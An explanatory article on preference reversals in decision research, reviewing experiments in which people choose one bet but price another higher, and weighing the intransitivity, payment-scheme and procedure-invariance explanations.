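# Preference reversals between choosing, rating and pricing

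## Three ways to ask what someone prefers

A preference reversal occurs when a person ranks two options one way under one method of asking and the opposite way under another. The standard example uses two bets that pay nothing if lost. The first gives 28 chances in 36 of winning $10, and researchers call it an H bet for its high chance of a modest prize. The second gives 3 chances in 36 of winning $100, and they call it an L bet for its low chance of a large one. The average payouts are close, at about $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose the H bet when they have to pick one to play, but put the higher price on the L bet when they have to name the lowest price at which they would sell each.

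*The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006, a reprint of their 1990 article) describes the order that prices give as systematically different from the order that choices give. Because the difference is systematic, averaging the two kinds of answer would not resolve it. This is a problem for anyone who treats such answers as measurements of what people want. Economists do this when they estimate attitudes to risk, and AI developers do it when they train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to score another model's outputs.

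### Choosing, rating, pricing and matching

A response mode is the kind of answer a question calls for. The simplest is choice, in which the person picks one of two options. If the person has a single stable ranking, a choice shows which option ranks higher but not how strongly the person prefers it.

A rating puts each option on a scale, such as attractiveness from low to high. The scale has no natural unit, so a gap of two points may mean more to one person than to another. Even so, someone with a stable ranking should never give the option they prefer a lower score.

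In pricing, the person names a sum of money for each option. The researcher usually wants the cash equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the person finds exactly as good as the option. Prices should rank options in the same order as choices and ratings do, and they also show in dollars how far apart the options are.

A matching task leaves one value blank, and the person fills it in to make two options equally attractive. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, first published in 1988) gives an example with two bets, a 10% chance of $2,500 and an unstated chance of $750. The person states the chance of $750 that would make the bets equally attractive. Someone who answers "4 in 10" should choose the $750 bet if its chance is 5 in 10, and the other bet if it is 3 in 10. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and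 colleagues, 2026) groups pricing and matching together as valuation tasks, because in both the person states a number that makes two options equal. The number can be a sum of money, such as the sure amount worth as much as a 60% chance of $30, or a probability, such as the chance of $20 worth as much as a 60% chance of $30.

A researcher can ask for a selling price, the least a person would accept to give up a bet they own, or a buying price, the most they would pay to get one. In theory the two should be nearly equal for small stakes, differing slightly because an owner of the bet starts out a little richer than a buyer. In practice the choice between them matters a good deal. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) tabulates two of the earliest experiments, both with imaginary payoffs. People chose the H bet but priced the L bet higher in 42.5% of cases when they stated selling prices, and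 in 27.1% when they stated buying prices. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

A selling price equals the cash equivalent only if sellers state their true minimum, and they ordinarily have a reason to ask for more. Experimenters therefore often use a payment scheme that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. The owner of a bet names a price, and then a random device generates an offer. If the offer is at or above the named price, the owner sells for the amount offered. Otherwise the owner keeps the bet and plays it. Suppose the bet is worth exactly £3 to its owner. Naming £4 would mean missing an offer of £3.50, and naming £2 would mean having to sell if the offer were £2.50, so the owner does best by naming £3.

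### What procedure invariance requires

Procedure invariance is the expectation that all these questions should produce the same ranking. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compare it with measuring weight. You can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on a pan balance or by weighing each one separately, and you would expect the same answer either way.

For a bet and a sure sum the principle has an exact form, which the psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, sets out. Write B for the bet, X for the sum, C(B) for the cash equivalent the person states, ≻ for "is preferred to" and ~ for "is exactly as good as". Then:

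- B ≻ X if and only if C(B) > X
- B ~ X if and only if C(B) = X

Someone who prices the H bet at $7 should therefore choose the bet over a sure $6, but choose a sure $8 over the bet.

Suppose someone chooses the H bet over the L bet but prices the H bet at $7 and the L bet at $9. If procedure invariance holds, a sure $7 is as good as the H bet, the H bet is better than the L bet, and the L bet is as good as a sure $9. It follows that $7 is better than $9. Since nobody believes that, at least one step in this reasoning must be wrong.

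A preference reversal implies a failure of procedure invariance, transitivity, or both, but does not by itself show which. Procedure invariance fails when the prices a person states are not the sums at which they would actually switch between money and bet. For example, a person who prices the L bet at $9 but takes a sure $8 over it has violated procedure invariance. Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It concerns consistency among choices, so researchers can test it without asking for prices. A person who chooses the H bet over the L bet, the L bet over a sure $8, and the sure $8 over the H bet has violated transitivity.

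Procedure invariance also differs from description invariance, the principle that a ranking should not depend on how the options are worded. The H bet could also be described as "8 chances in 36 of getting nothing, and $10 otherwise". If people like the bet less when it is worded this way, the description caused the change, because the question they answer is the same. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) made this kind of effect famous as "framing" in *Choices, Values, and Frames*. In a reversal between choice and price, the wording of the bets can stay exactly the same while the request changes.

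Both principles assume that the frames or procedures being compared are equivalent, but those that look equivalent may not be. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues point out that the classical norms assume people have the same information in every context, whereas a frame or procedure often contains subtle cues. Being asked for a minimum selling price, for instance, could suggest that a buyer is waiting. If people reasonably update on such a cue, their answers will differ between procedures without being incoherent. This objection is stronger in shops and negotiations than in a laboratory that states every probability and payoff, but it means that logical equivalence is only a first check on whether answers should match.

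### Two things that change at once

People usually choose with both options in front of them. They usually rate and price one option at a time. An experiment that sets choices against prices therefore changes the response mode and, along with it, what psychologists call the evaluation mode: joint evaluation when the options are side by side, separate evaluation when each appears alone. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, credit the distinction to Goldstein and Einhorn, who drew it in 1987. (Their own term for the response mode is "evaluation scale".)

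A 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, described by Hsee and colleagues, shows how easily evaluation mode, meaning whether people see options together or one at a time, can be confounded with the type of answer they give. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbor and considered ways to settle it. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each side $500. Of those who saw the settlements together and said which was more acceptable, 75% favored the first. Of those who saw them one at a time and rated each on a scale, 71% rated the second more acceptable. This was the original demonstration that evaluation mode can reverse a preference, but the two conditions also differed in the type of answer, since one asked for a comparison and the other for ratings.

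Laying the two factors out in a table helps.

| | Joint evaluation: both options in view | Separate evaluation: one option at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing** | Pick one of the two bets | Accept or refuse a bet offered alone |
| **Pricing** | Name a price for each bet with both in view | Name a price for a bet seen alone |

The usual experiment on bets compares joint choice (the top left cell) with separate pricing (the bottom right cell), so any difference could come from either response mode or evaluation mode. Comparing two cells in the same column isolates response mode, and comparing two in the same row isolates evaluation mode. Three cells are enough to split the difference into two steps, from joint choice to joint pricing and then to separate pricing. But the size of each step may depend on which factor changes first, because a change of response mode could matter more when people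 see one option than when they see two. Testing this requires all four cells. The top right cell is hard to fill because a person may accept both bets when they are offered one at a time, which leaves no ranking to compare. Ratings often make a more practical row because people can give them in either column.

Some comparisons stay within a single row or column, and they suggest that each factor can reverse a ranking on its own. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, acknowledge that their choice task used joint evaluation while their pricing and happiness tasks used separate evaluation, and they emphasize the comparison between the latter two. Their 158 students considered two pairs of options, one option at a time. The first pair was an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and the second offered the same prizes with chances of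 20% and 25%. In one task students stated a minimum selling price, and in the other they marked a point between a sad face and a happy face. Leaving ties aside, the most common pattern in prices favored the $4,000 prize in both pairs, which also had the higher expected value. The most common pattern in happiness ratings favored the safer option in both pairs. Both tasks used separate evaluation, so evaluation mode cannot explain the difference. The prizes were hypothetical, and many students gave tied answers.

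Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, instead held the response mode fixed and varied whether people evaluated the options together or separately. Everyone stated how much they would pay, but some people priced two second-hand music dictionaries side by side and others saw and priced only one. The dictionary with the higher average price differed between the two conditions. Hsee attributes the reversal to how easily people can judge an attribute without something to compare it with.

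Real tasks do not always fit in one cell. Hsee and colleagues regard joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, since someone who sees options one after another may well remember the earlier ones. Separate evaluation is pure only when different people see different options. In the typical bet experiment, the same person chooses between two bets and also prices each of them, so the pricing is partly joint evaluation. Matching belongs toward the bottom left, because the person sees both options but answers with a quantity.

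Even pricing a single bet involves comparing it with sums of money, which can be hard or easy. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduced the classic reversals with bets, then eliminated them by making the options easier to compare with prices. A similar change removed reversals between payments due at different dates. The table's labels therefore leave out an important factor, the difficulty of the comparison in each cell.

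### Reversals, ties and shifts in level

Suppose someone would sell the H bet for $7 and the L bet for $9, but would pay only $4 and $5 to acquire them. This is a shift in level: both prices drop, but their order stays the same, so it doesn't affect which bet the person prefers. Strictly, it does break the biconditional above, because the H bet is worth more than a sure $6 by its selling price and less by its buying price. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) produced both shifts in level and changes in order in the same set of experiments. When they altered the mix of gambles so that most had low or most had high expected values, people's judgments moved but the order hardly changed. When they switched from attractiveness ratings to buying prices, the order changed.

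Tied ratings can be mistaken for a reversal. Someone who mildly prefers one of two bets may rate both a 4 on a five-point scale, then show the preference when forced to choose. Forced choice has the opposite defect, because a person with no preference must still pick something. To address the first problem, Schneider and Shor gave some participants a slider with 2,000 positions instead of five points. To address the second, they gave some an "indifferent" option in the choice task. Hsee makes a similar distinction for evaluation mode. If people prefer one option when they see both but show no preference when they see only one, the preference has faded. It counts as a reversal only if they then prefer the other option.

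Some choices will disagree with prices simply because people misread questions or change their minds. Such mistakes should produce both standard reversals, where the person chooses the H bet but prices the L bet higher, and non-standard reversals, where the person chooses L but prices H higher. Braga therefore takes the imbalance between the two kinds to be what needs explaining. The early selling-price experiment found 42.5% standard reversals and 3.1% non-standard reversals. Leaving ties aside, the difference of 39.4 percentage points equals the share of people choosing the H bet minus the share pricing it higher, because people who answer consistently add equally to both shares.

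O'Donoghue and colleagues show that even a large imbalance is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing and pricing need not be equally error-prone. Suppose someone who truly prefers the H bet to a sure $6 does each task a hundred times. If choosing is the noisier task, this person might choose the bet 60 times and price it above $6 in 90 trials, even though their preference never changes. As long as errors are as likely to push an answer up as down, a stable preference should put both figures on the same side of 50. Experiments almost never put the same question to the same person often enough to check this. They pool single answers from many people, whose preferences differ and whose errors may differ as well.

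## Choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on the other

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, predicted the reversal before anyone had observed it. They based the prediction on their work on which features of a gamble people pay attention to. In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (2006, a reprint of their 1968 article), they describe a simple gamble by four numbers: the chance of winning, the amount to win, the chance of losing and the amount to lose. They argue that people pay more attention to some of these than to others. For example, someone with very little money might look almost entirely at the amount to lose.

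The 1968 study also found that people relied most on the probabilities when they chose between gambles or rated how attractive they were, and most on the payoffs when they named a price. Their prices depended mostly on the amount to win for gambles they liked and on the amount to lose for gambles they disliked. Slovic and Lichtenstein suspected that having to answer in dollars drew people's attention to the dollar amounts in the gamble.

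If they were right, they could design pairs of gambles for which the two questions would produce opposite rankings. In one of their pairs, the H bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The L bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. They predicted that the same person would choose the H bet, going mainly by the chance of winning, but ask a higher price for the L bet, going mainly by the prize.

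### Three experiments with students

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments to test whether people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In each experiment, people first chose between paired bets and later priced the same bets one at a time.

The first experiment used 173 male undergraduates and imaginary stakes. After each choice, the students rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had picked, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket to each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Across six pairs, they chose the H bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 11.6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the L bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the H bet, and only 29 ever made a non-standard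 reversal. Indifference does not seem to explain the reversals, because students who chose the H bet and then priced the L bet higher had rated their preference at 3.10 on average, against 3.06 when choice and price agreed.

In the second experiment, 66 students gave buying prices for 49 pairs of bets, again with imaginary stakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected fewer reversals than with selling prices, because people ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers and have far more room to overprice an L bet than an H bet. Selling prices for L bets had averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, whereas buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. Standard reversals were less common, as expected, and non-standard reversals rose to 12.7% of cases. Expected utility theory does not help to explain the difference, because it allows no reversals with selling prices but some with buying prices,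 where a buyer who wins is left with the prize minus the price.

With so many pairs of bets, the researchers could also check which features mattered for each task. Students chose the H bet 73% of the time when the L bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the H bet did. The size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The larger the L bet's prize was relative to the H bet's, the more students priced the L bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the number choosing the H bet hardly changed (−0.03). The chances of winning varied too little within each type of bet to show any effect. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that people use different features when they choose and when they price, but it doesn't confirm that probabilities drive choices.

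For the third experiment the researchers recruited only 14 students, tested them individually and had them play the bets on a roulette wheel. The students made every choice and named every selling price three times. Before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers, and only the final answers counted. A Becker–DeGroot–Marschak payment scheme gave them a reason to state their true minimum price. Standard reversals still made up 32.1% of cases and non-standard reversals 4.8%.

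Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of these students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter then described a "money pump" to the other five. If someone prices the L bet at $9 and the H bet at $7 but prefers to play the H bet, a trader could sell them the L bet for $9, swap it for the H bet, and buy the H bet back for $7. The trader would then have both bets again and a $2 profit, and could repeat the cycle. After hearing this, three more students changed their answers and two refused to change anything. One student said the L bet's value had changed when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something", which suggests that evaluation mode played a part as well as response mode.

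### Gamblers in Las Vegas

Harold Lindman reported similar results in 1971 from a different design with imaginary money. According to Braga, the gamble with the highest average price in Lindman's experiment tended not to be the one people chose most often. But by the sixth time through the tasks, prices matched choices more closely, so practice may weaken the effect.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the experiment with people who gambled their own money, and reported it in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), the manuscript of an article that appeared in 1973. They set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Each player bought 250 chips and chose how much each chip was worth, from 5 cents to $5. Over ten weeks 44 people, at least seven of whom worked as dealers in the city, completed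 53 games. Nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, but the players' results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75.

Half the pairs contained favorable bets. In one pair, the H bet gave 10 chances in 12 of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3, and the L bet gave 3 chances in 12 of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21. Players chose the H bet from favorable pairs 229 times and priced the L bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They chose the L bet 255 times and priced the H bet higher in only 25 of those cases (10%).

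The other pairs were mirror images of these, with wins and losses swapped, so that every bet lost money on average. The H bet in the example became 10 chances in 12 of losing 9 chips, and the L bet became 3 chances in 12 of losing 91. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that the reversal would run the other way. They assumed that people price a bad bet by starting from the possible loss and adjusting too little for the chance of avoiding it. If so, people will pay too much to get rid of the large-loss bet, even when they would choose it over the other. Players chose the large-loss bet 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76%) they gave it the lower price, meaning they would pay more to get rid of it. The opposite reversal occurred in 46 of the 236 cases (20%) where they chose the small-loss bet.

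The unfavorable bets help rule out two alternative explanations for the original effect. Players might ask high prices because they think overpricing is clever, or because they would rather play a bet than sell it. Either motive would also raise the price of an unfavorable bet, but the predicted reversal requires a price that is too low.

Still, the evidence from the unfavorable bets is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers dropped 182 of the 530 unfavorable pairs, mostly because the player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other. They reasoned that people price a bet they like differently from a bet they dislike, so they had no prediction for such pairs. But in 134 of the dropped pairs the large-loss bet had the higher price, which should be uncommon under their theory. Including the dropped pairs could have shrunk the imbalance or even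 reversed it, depending on which bets the players had chosen. This is less of a problem for the favorable bets, where the researchers dropped only 46 pairs.

### Two economists try to discredit the effect

Grether and Plott (1979), *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, was the first published response from economists. The abstract describes their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggest that people do not optimize anything even when they make the simplest choices, which would be a worse problem for economics than a failure of transitivity.

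Braga sets out Grether and Plott's main objections to the earlier experiments. Most of the bets were imaginary, so the students had no reason to put effort into their answers and may have fallen back on crude rules of thumb. The 1971 experiment with real play did not satisfy Grether and Plott, because students bet points and learned only at the end how much money the points were worth. Real play also raised a new problem, because people who play every bet become richer or poorer as they go, or expect to, and their attitude to risk may change with their wealth. Finally, the words "minimum selling price" might lead people to ask for too much out of a habit of bargaining, even when the payment scheme makes that costly.

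In their first experiment, Grether and Plott used the same pairs of bets as the 1971 study and divided people into two groups. One group received a flat $7. The other could win or lose real money on the bets, but only one task, drawn at random at the end, counted for payment. Because winnings could not build up, changes in wealth could not cause reversals. Experimenters have used this method of payment widely since.

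Both groups showed many standard reversals and few non-standard ones. When people in the flat-fee group chose an H bet, they put a higher price on the L bet 56% of the time. In the real-money group, the figure was 70%. A second experiment tested the bargaining explanation by asking people for each bet's cash equivalent without mentioning selling. Reversals remained about as frequent. Grether and Plott concluded that the effect was real and inconsistent with standard preference theory.

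Other economists suspected that the stakes were still too small. In 1982 Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the bets by 100 and used play money, then divided 2,000 real Swiss francs among 84 people in proportion to their play winnings. People reversed 45% of their choices of H bets, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. The same year, Reilly put $4 in cash on each desk at the start, because he had learned that some participants in an earlier experiment had not believed the money was real. He found fewer reversals, but he had also changed other things, so it is hard to say how much the cash contributed. Telling people each bet's expected value also reduced reversals, though they remained common.

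These results are strong evidence that reversals persist when people have money at stake. The evidence is weaker for large sums, because a typical participant stood to gain or lose a few dollars, or a few dozen in the casino.

### Why the imbalance matters more than the total

Adding up all the cases in which choice and price disagree can give a misleading measure of the effect, as the table shows. The 1971 figures come from the paper, and the casino figures are shares of the favorable pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analyzed.

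| Experiment | Standard | Non-standard | Total | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, imaginary stakes, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.6% | 39.4 |
| 1971, imaginary stakes, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 14.4 |
| 1971, real play, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 27.3 |
| Las Vegas, favorable bets | 38.2% | 5.2% | 43.4% | 33.1 |

The buying-price experiment has slightly more total reversals than the real-play experiment, but the difference between the rates of the two kinds of reversal is about half as large. Mistakes produce both kinds, so a high total may mostly reflect noisy answers.

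Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could account for everything. Suppose people truly prefer the H bet with probability p, whichever way the researcher asks. They pick the wrong bet with probability r when they choose, and put the two prices in the wrong order with probability s. A standard reversal can then come about in two ways. Someone who prefers the H bet chooses correctly but misprices, or someone who prefers the L bet chooses wrongly but prices correctly:

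standard reversals = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

Call this share b, and the share of non-standard reversals c. Let a be the share who favor the H bet in both tasks, and d the share who favor the L bet in both. Solving for p gives:

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The left side cannot exceed 0.25, the value it takes when p is one half. In the first experiment a, b, c and d were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which makes the right side about 0.29. The right side was also above 0.25 in the other two experiments, so no value of p fits exactly. Since the excess was small, Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried the closest possible value, one half. Under the model, the two kinds of reversal should then be equally common, however often people make mistakes, but their frequencies clearly differed in all three experiments.

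But the test depends on its assumption about errors. Braga points out in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that pricing errors need not be equally likely in both directions. Suppose the bets are a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32, and someone is so inattentive that they price each bet at random between zero and its prize. They will price the L bet higher 87.5% of the time, because its larger prize allows higher prices. If they prefer the H bet and choose it, they will usually produce a standard reversal, so carelessness alone can cause a large imbalance. The 14 students who priced every bet three times with reminders are unlikely to have been this inattentive, but milder inattention could have inflated the rates in the large classroom experiments.

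Braga also doubts a widely used measure of the effect, and therefore the conclusion that real money made reversals stronger. Grether and Plott's 56% and 70% are shares of the people who chose the H bet, and such shares can rise while reversals become rarer. Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose the H bet and 36 of them price the L bet higher, a rate of 60%. In another group of 100, only 30 choose the H bet and 21 of them price the L bet higher. The rate is now 70%, but there are 15 fewer standard reversals. It is safer to conclude from Grether and Plott's result only that money did not remove the effect.

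### Recent experiments

López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, ran the experiment with 325 people in Madrid and Montpellier. Each person saw three pairs of bets, such as 26 chances in 30 of winning €9 and 3 chances in 30 of winning €80. They chose one bet from each pair and priced both. At the end, the computer picked one pair and one of the two tasks, and the person played the bet they had favored in that task. Standard reversals made up 17.1% of the 975 cases, and non-standard reversals 7.0%. About two thirds of the participants never made a standard reversal, while the 14 people who made one on every pair made a quarter of them.

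Standard reversals were much rarer than in the early experiments, but non-standard ones were not. One possible reason is that participants could say they were indifferent when they chose, and López-Pérez and Spiegelman counted only strict disagreements as reversals. Standard reversals still outnumbered non-standard ones, partly because participants chose the H bet about twice as often as the L bet and so had about twice as many opportunities for a standard reversal. Of those who chose the H bet, 27% priced the L bet higher, and of those who chose the L bet, 23% priced the H bet higher. If both groups had contradicted themselves at the same rate, the two kinds of reversal would have made up about 16% and 8% of cases, close to what the experiment found. The same calculation for the first 1971 experiment gives about 23% and 22%, whereas the actual figures were 42.5% and 3.1%.

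A larger collection of experiments shows the usual pattern but doesn't establish its cause. O'Donoghue and colleagues assembled 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations. Some studied classic reversals, and others used lists of choices between a bet and different sums. The researchers also included 424 comparisons from two recent papers. In roughly 70–80% of these experiments and comparisons, people favored the safer option more often when choosing than when valuing. But even under the researchers' strictest assumption about noise, only 20% of the 323 experiments showed a statistically significant difference from what stable preferences could produce.

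Median prices can be used to test some of these noise explanations, because a few extreme answers have little effect on a median. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang had 151 people choose between bets such as a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50, with real payments. Most choices favored the safer bets, but when people valued the bets in money, the median value was higher for the riskier bet in almost every comparison. This contradicts any model in which, despite noise, the bet most people choose also has the higher median price.

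## Testing three explanations: intransitivity, the payment scheme and the method of asking

A standard reversal seems to imply that the person prefers less money to more. The answers give C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L), where C(H) and C(L) are again the stated prices, even though C(L) is the larger sum. The two indifferences (~) depend on procedure invariance, and combining the three relations depends on transitivity.

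Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden rejected transitivity, because people who anticipate regret can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Holt, Karni and Safra, and Segal kept transitivity but argued that the way experimenters pay people can distort the choices and prices people give. Slovic and Lichtenstein rejected procedure invariance, the assumption that preferences don't depend on the method of asking, and argued that people think differently when they price bets than when they choose between them.

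The answer mattered a lot to economists. Braga points out that people whose preferences are intransitive, or violate other axioms of expected utility theory, may still be picking the outcome they like best. People whose ranking depends on which question they are asked are not doing so in any usual sense.

### Regret theory

Regret theory assumes that people judge an option partly by comparing its result with what the rejected option would have paid. This can produce a cycle of preferences. For example, suppose a bag holds three numbered balls, and a single draw determines what each option pays.

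| | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L bet | $18 | $0 | $0 |
| H bet | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Sure sum | $6 | $6 | $6 |

Suppose also that the person weighs an advantage on any ball by the square of its size in dollars, so that one large regret outweighs two regrets half as big. The L bet is $8 ahead of the H bet on ball 1 (64 points) and the H bet is $10 ahead on ball 2 (100 points), so the person chooses the H bet. They choose the L bet over the sure $6, by 144 points to 72. But they choose the sure $6 over the H bet, by 36 points to 32, because missing $6 on ball 3 outweighs missing $4 on each of the other two balls.

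This person chooses H over L, L over $6, and $6 over H. Their cash equivalents are about $7.46 for L and $5.86 for H. If they state those prices truthfully, they will show a standard reversal even though their preferences don't change from one task to the other.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, give the general form. A function Ψ(x, y) measures the net pull of getting x when the other option would have paid y, and Ψ(y, x) is the same number with the opposite sign. If event i has probability pᵢ, and options A and B pay aᵢ and bᵢ when it happens, a person prefers A to B when

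Σ pᵢ Ψ(aᵢ, bᵢ) > 0.

The theory also assumes regret aversion, so large differences count disproportionately. Formally, if x > y > z, then Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). The squares in the example satisfy this condition, since 144 > 64 + 16.

Regret aversion also rules out the opposite cycle, in which the person chooses L over H, H over the sure sum, and the sure sum over L. That cycle requires all three net scores to be zero or more, but in the example they are −36, −4 and −72. With other payoffs and probabilities, the scores always add up to less than zero if the H bet wins whenever the L bet does and losing the L bet is no worse than losing the H bet. The theory therefore predicts the imbalance between standard and non-standard reversals, at least for bets with this structure.

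However, it cannot explain every standard reversal. Someone who prefers the H bet to the L bet must also prefer a sure $10 to the L bet, because the sure $10 pays the same as the H bet on balls 1 and 2 and more on ball 3. They should therefore price the L bet below $10, the H bet's prize. But Braga notes that in many standard reversals people price the L bet well above the H bet's prize.

### How a payment scheme could distort prices

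The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak scheme gives the owner of a bet a reason to name its true cash equivalent, but the argument for this relies on an unstated assumption. In Braga's example, a bet is worth £2.50 to its owner, and prices and random offers must be whole pounds from £1 to £5. The table compares naming £3 with naming £4.

| Random offer | Owner names £3 | Owner names £4 |
|---|---|---|
| £1 or £2 | Keeps the bet | Keeps the bet |
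| £3 | Receives £3 | Keeps the bet |
| £4 or £5 | Receives the offer | Receives the offer |

The two prices lead to different results only if the offer is £3. The owner would rather have £3 than the bet, so £3 is the better price to name if the owner's preferences satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom holds that a preference between two things should not change when each becomes one part of a lottery whose other parts are identical. Someone who takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but takes a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, violates the axiom, because the second pair is the first pair with a one in four chance of getting to play. Such a person might prefer to name £4.

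Karni and Safra considered a broad class of theories with transitive preferences and proved in 1987 that the problem arises in every one that violates independence. For each such theory, there are two bets that a person would rank one way by preference and the other way by the prices it is best to name. In their example, the H bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, and the L bet gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. A person with a particular set of transitive preferences has cash equivalents of $3.065 for the H bet and $3.038 for the L bet, and so chooses the H bet. But the best prices for this person to name are $3.43 for the H bet and $4.33 for the L bet, which looks like a standard reversal.

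Segal (1988) instead dropped the reduction axiom, which holds that people treat a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. If random offers range from $0 to $9.99, naming a price of $4 gives a 40% chance of playing the bet and a 60% chance of receiving some sum between $4 and $9.99. In Segal's model, a person replaces each part with its cash equivalent before weighing them up. In the worked example, this person chooses the H bet but prices it at $3.82 and the L bet at $3.85. Braga wonders whether anyone could find a more convincing example.

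Holt's 1986 argument concerns the practice of drawing one task at random for payment, which Grether and Plott had used to stop winnings from building up. Suppose a person chooses the H bet over the L bet, prices the H bet at $4 and the L bet at $5, and each of the three tasks has a one in three chance of counting. The person has in effect picked a package of three prospects. An experimenter can infer only that they prefer this package to one in which they chose the L bet and set the same prices. If their preferences satisfy the independence axiom, the two thirds that the packages share make no difference, so they must prefer H to L. But someone whose preferences violate the axiom might choose the H bet as part of the package even though they prefer the L bet on its own.

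These arguments show that reversals could arise from transitive preferences, but not that they usually do. Braga reports that the preferences in Karni and Safra's example would produce a non-standard reversal if the person also saw the experiment as one large lottery, as Holt assumes. Payment schemes also cannot explain reversals in experiments where payment did not depend on the answers. Loomes and colleagues mention two such experiments, the first two from 1971. One of these had the highest rate of standard reversals in the early studies.

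Harrison made a different objection, that the scheme penalizes mistakes too lightly. Suppose a bet is worth $3 and its owner names $4. If offers range from $0 to $9.99, the owner loses money only when the offer falls between $3 and $4, which happens one time in ten, and the loss is then about 50 cents on average. The expected loss is 5 cents, or about a quarter of a cent if only one of 18 tasks counts. In 1994 Harrison doubled the expected loss by halving the range of offers, but Braga reports that the rate of reversals hardly changed. People who don't notice that they are misstating a price will not respond to a higher penalty.

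### A sure sum between the two prices

Tversky and colleagues designed an experiment that could distinguish between the three explanations. They first replaced the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak scheme with an ordinal payoff scheme, which uses only the order of the prices. Each person priced both bets in a pair and chose one of them. If that pair was drawn for payment, a random device determined whether the person played the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher.

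Someone who favors the same bet in both tasks is certain to play it, while someone who reverses, in either the standard or the non-standard direction, has an even chance of playing either bet. A person who violates independence might want this even chance, but would have no obvious reason to prefer one kind of reversal as a way to get it. Under this scheme, the payment explanations therefore no longer predict that one kind of reversal will be more common than the other.

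The imbalance remained. In Study 1, people chose the H bet in 74% of cases but priced it higher in only 34%. Standard reversals made up 45% of responses and non-standard reversals 4%.

To separate intransitivity from a failure of procedure invariance, Tversky and colleagues set a sum of money, X, for each pair of bets and also asked people to choose between X and each bet. Suppose a person makes a standard reversal and X falls between their prices, so that C(L) > X > C(H). If the prices are accurate, the person should choose L over X and X over H, which forms a cycle with their earlier choice of H over L. If the choices do not form a cycle, at least one price must be inconsistent with them. The two choices involving X can form four patterns, which they counted in the 620 cases that met these conditions.

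| L bet against X | H bet against X | Diagnosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses L | Chooses X | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| Chooses X | Chooses X | L bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| Chooses L | Chooses H | H bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| Chooses X | Chooses H | Both | 18.4% |

In 84% of these cases, people priced the L bet above X and then took X over the L bet. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause of reversals is a failure of procedure invariance, chiefly the overpricing of L bets. They attributed this overpricing to the greater weight people give payoffs when they answer with a sum of money. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the choices, and the choices could be the mistaken answers.

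The diagnosis covers only about half of the standard reversals, because X fell outside the two prices in the rest. The diagnosed cases may not be typical, since badly overpricing the L bet widens the gap between the prices and makes X more likely to fall inside it. But even if every undiagnosed reversal came from intransitive preferences, about 45% of all standard reversals would still involve a price that conflicts with a choice. Regret theory also predicts a cycle whenever X lies between the two cash equivalents, so its prediction should have held in the diagnosed cases.

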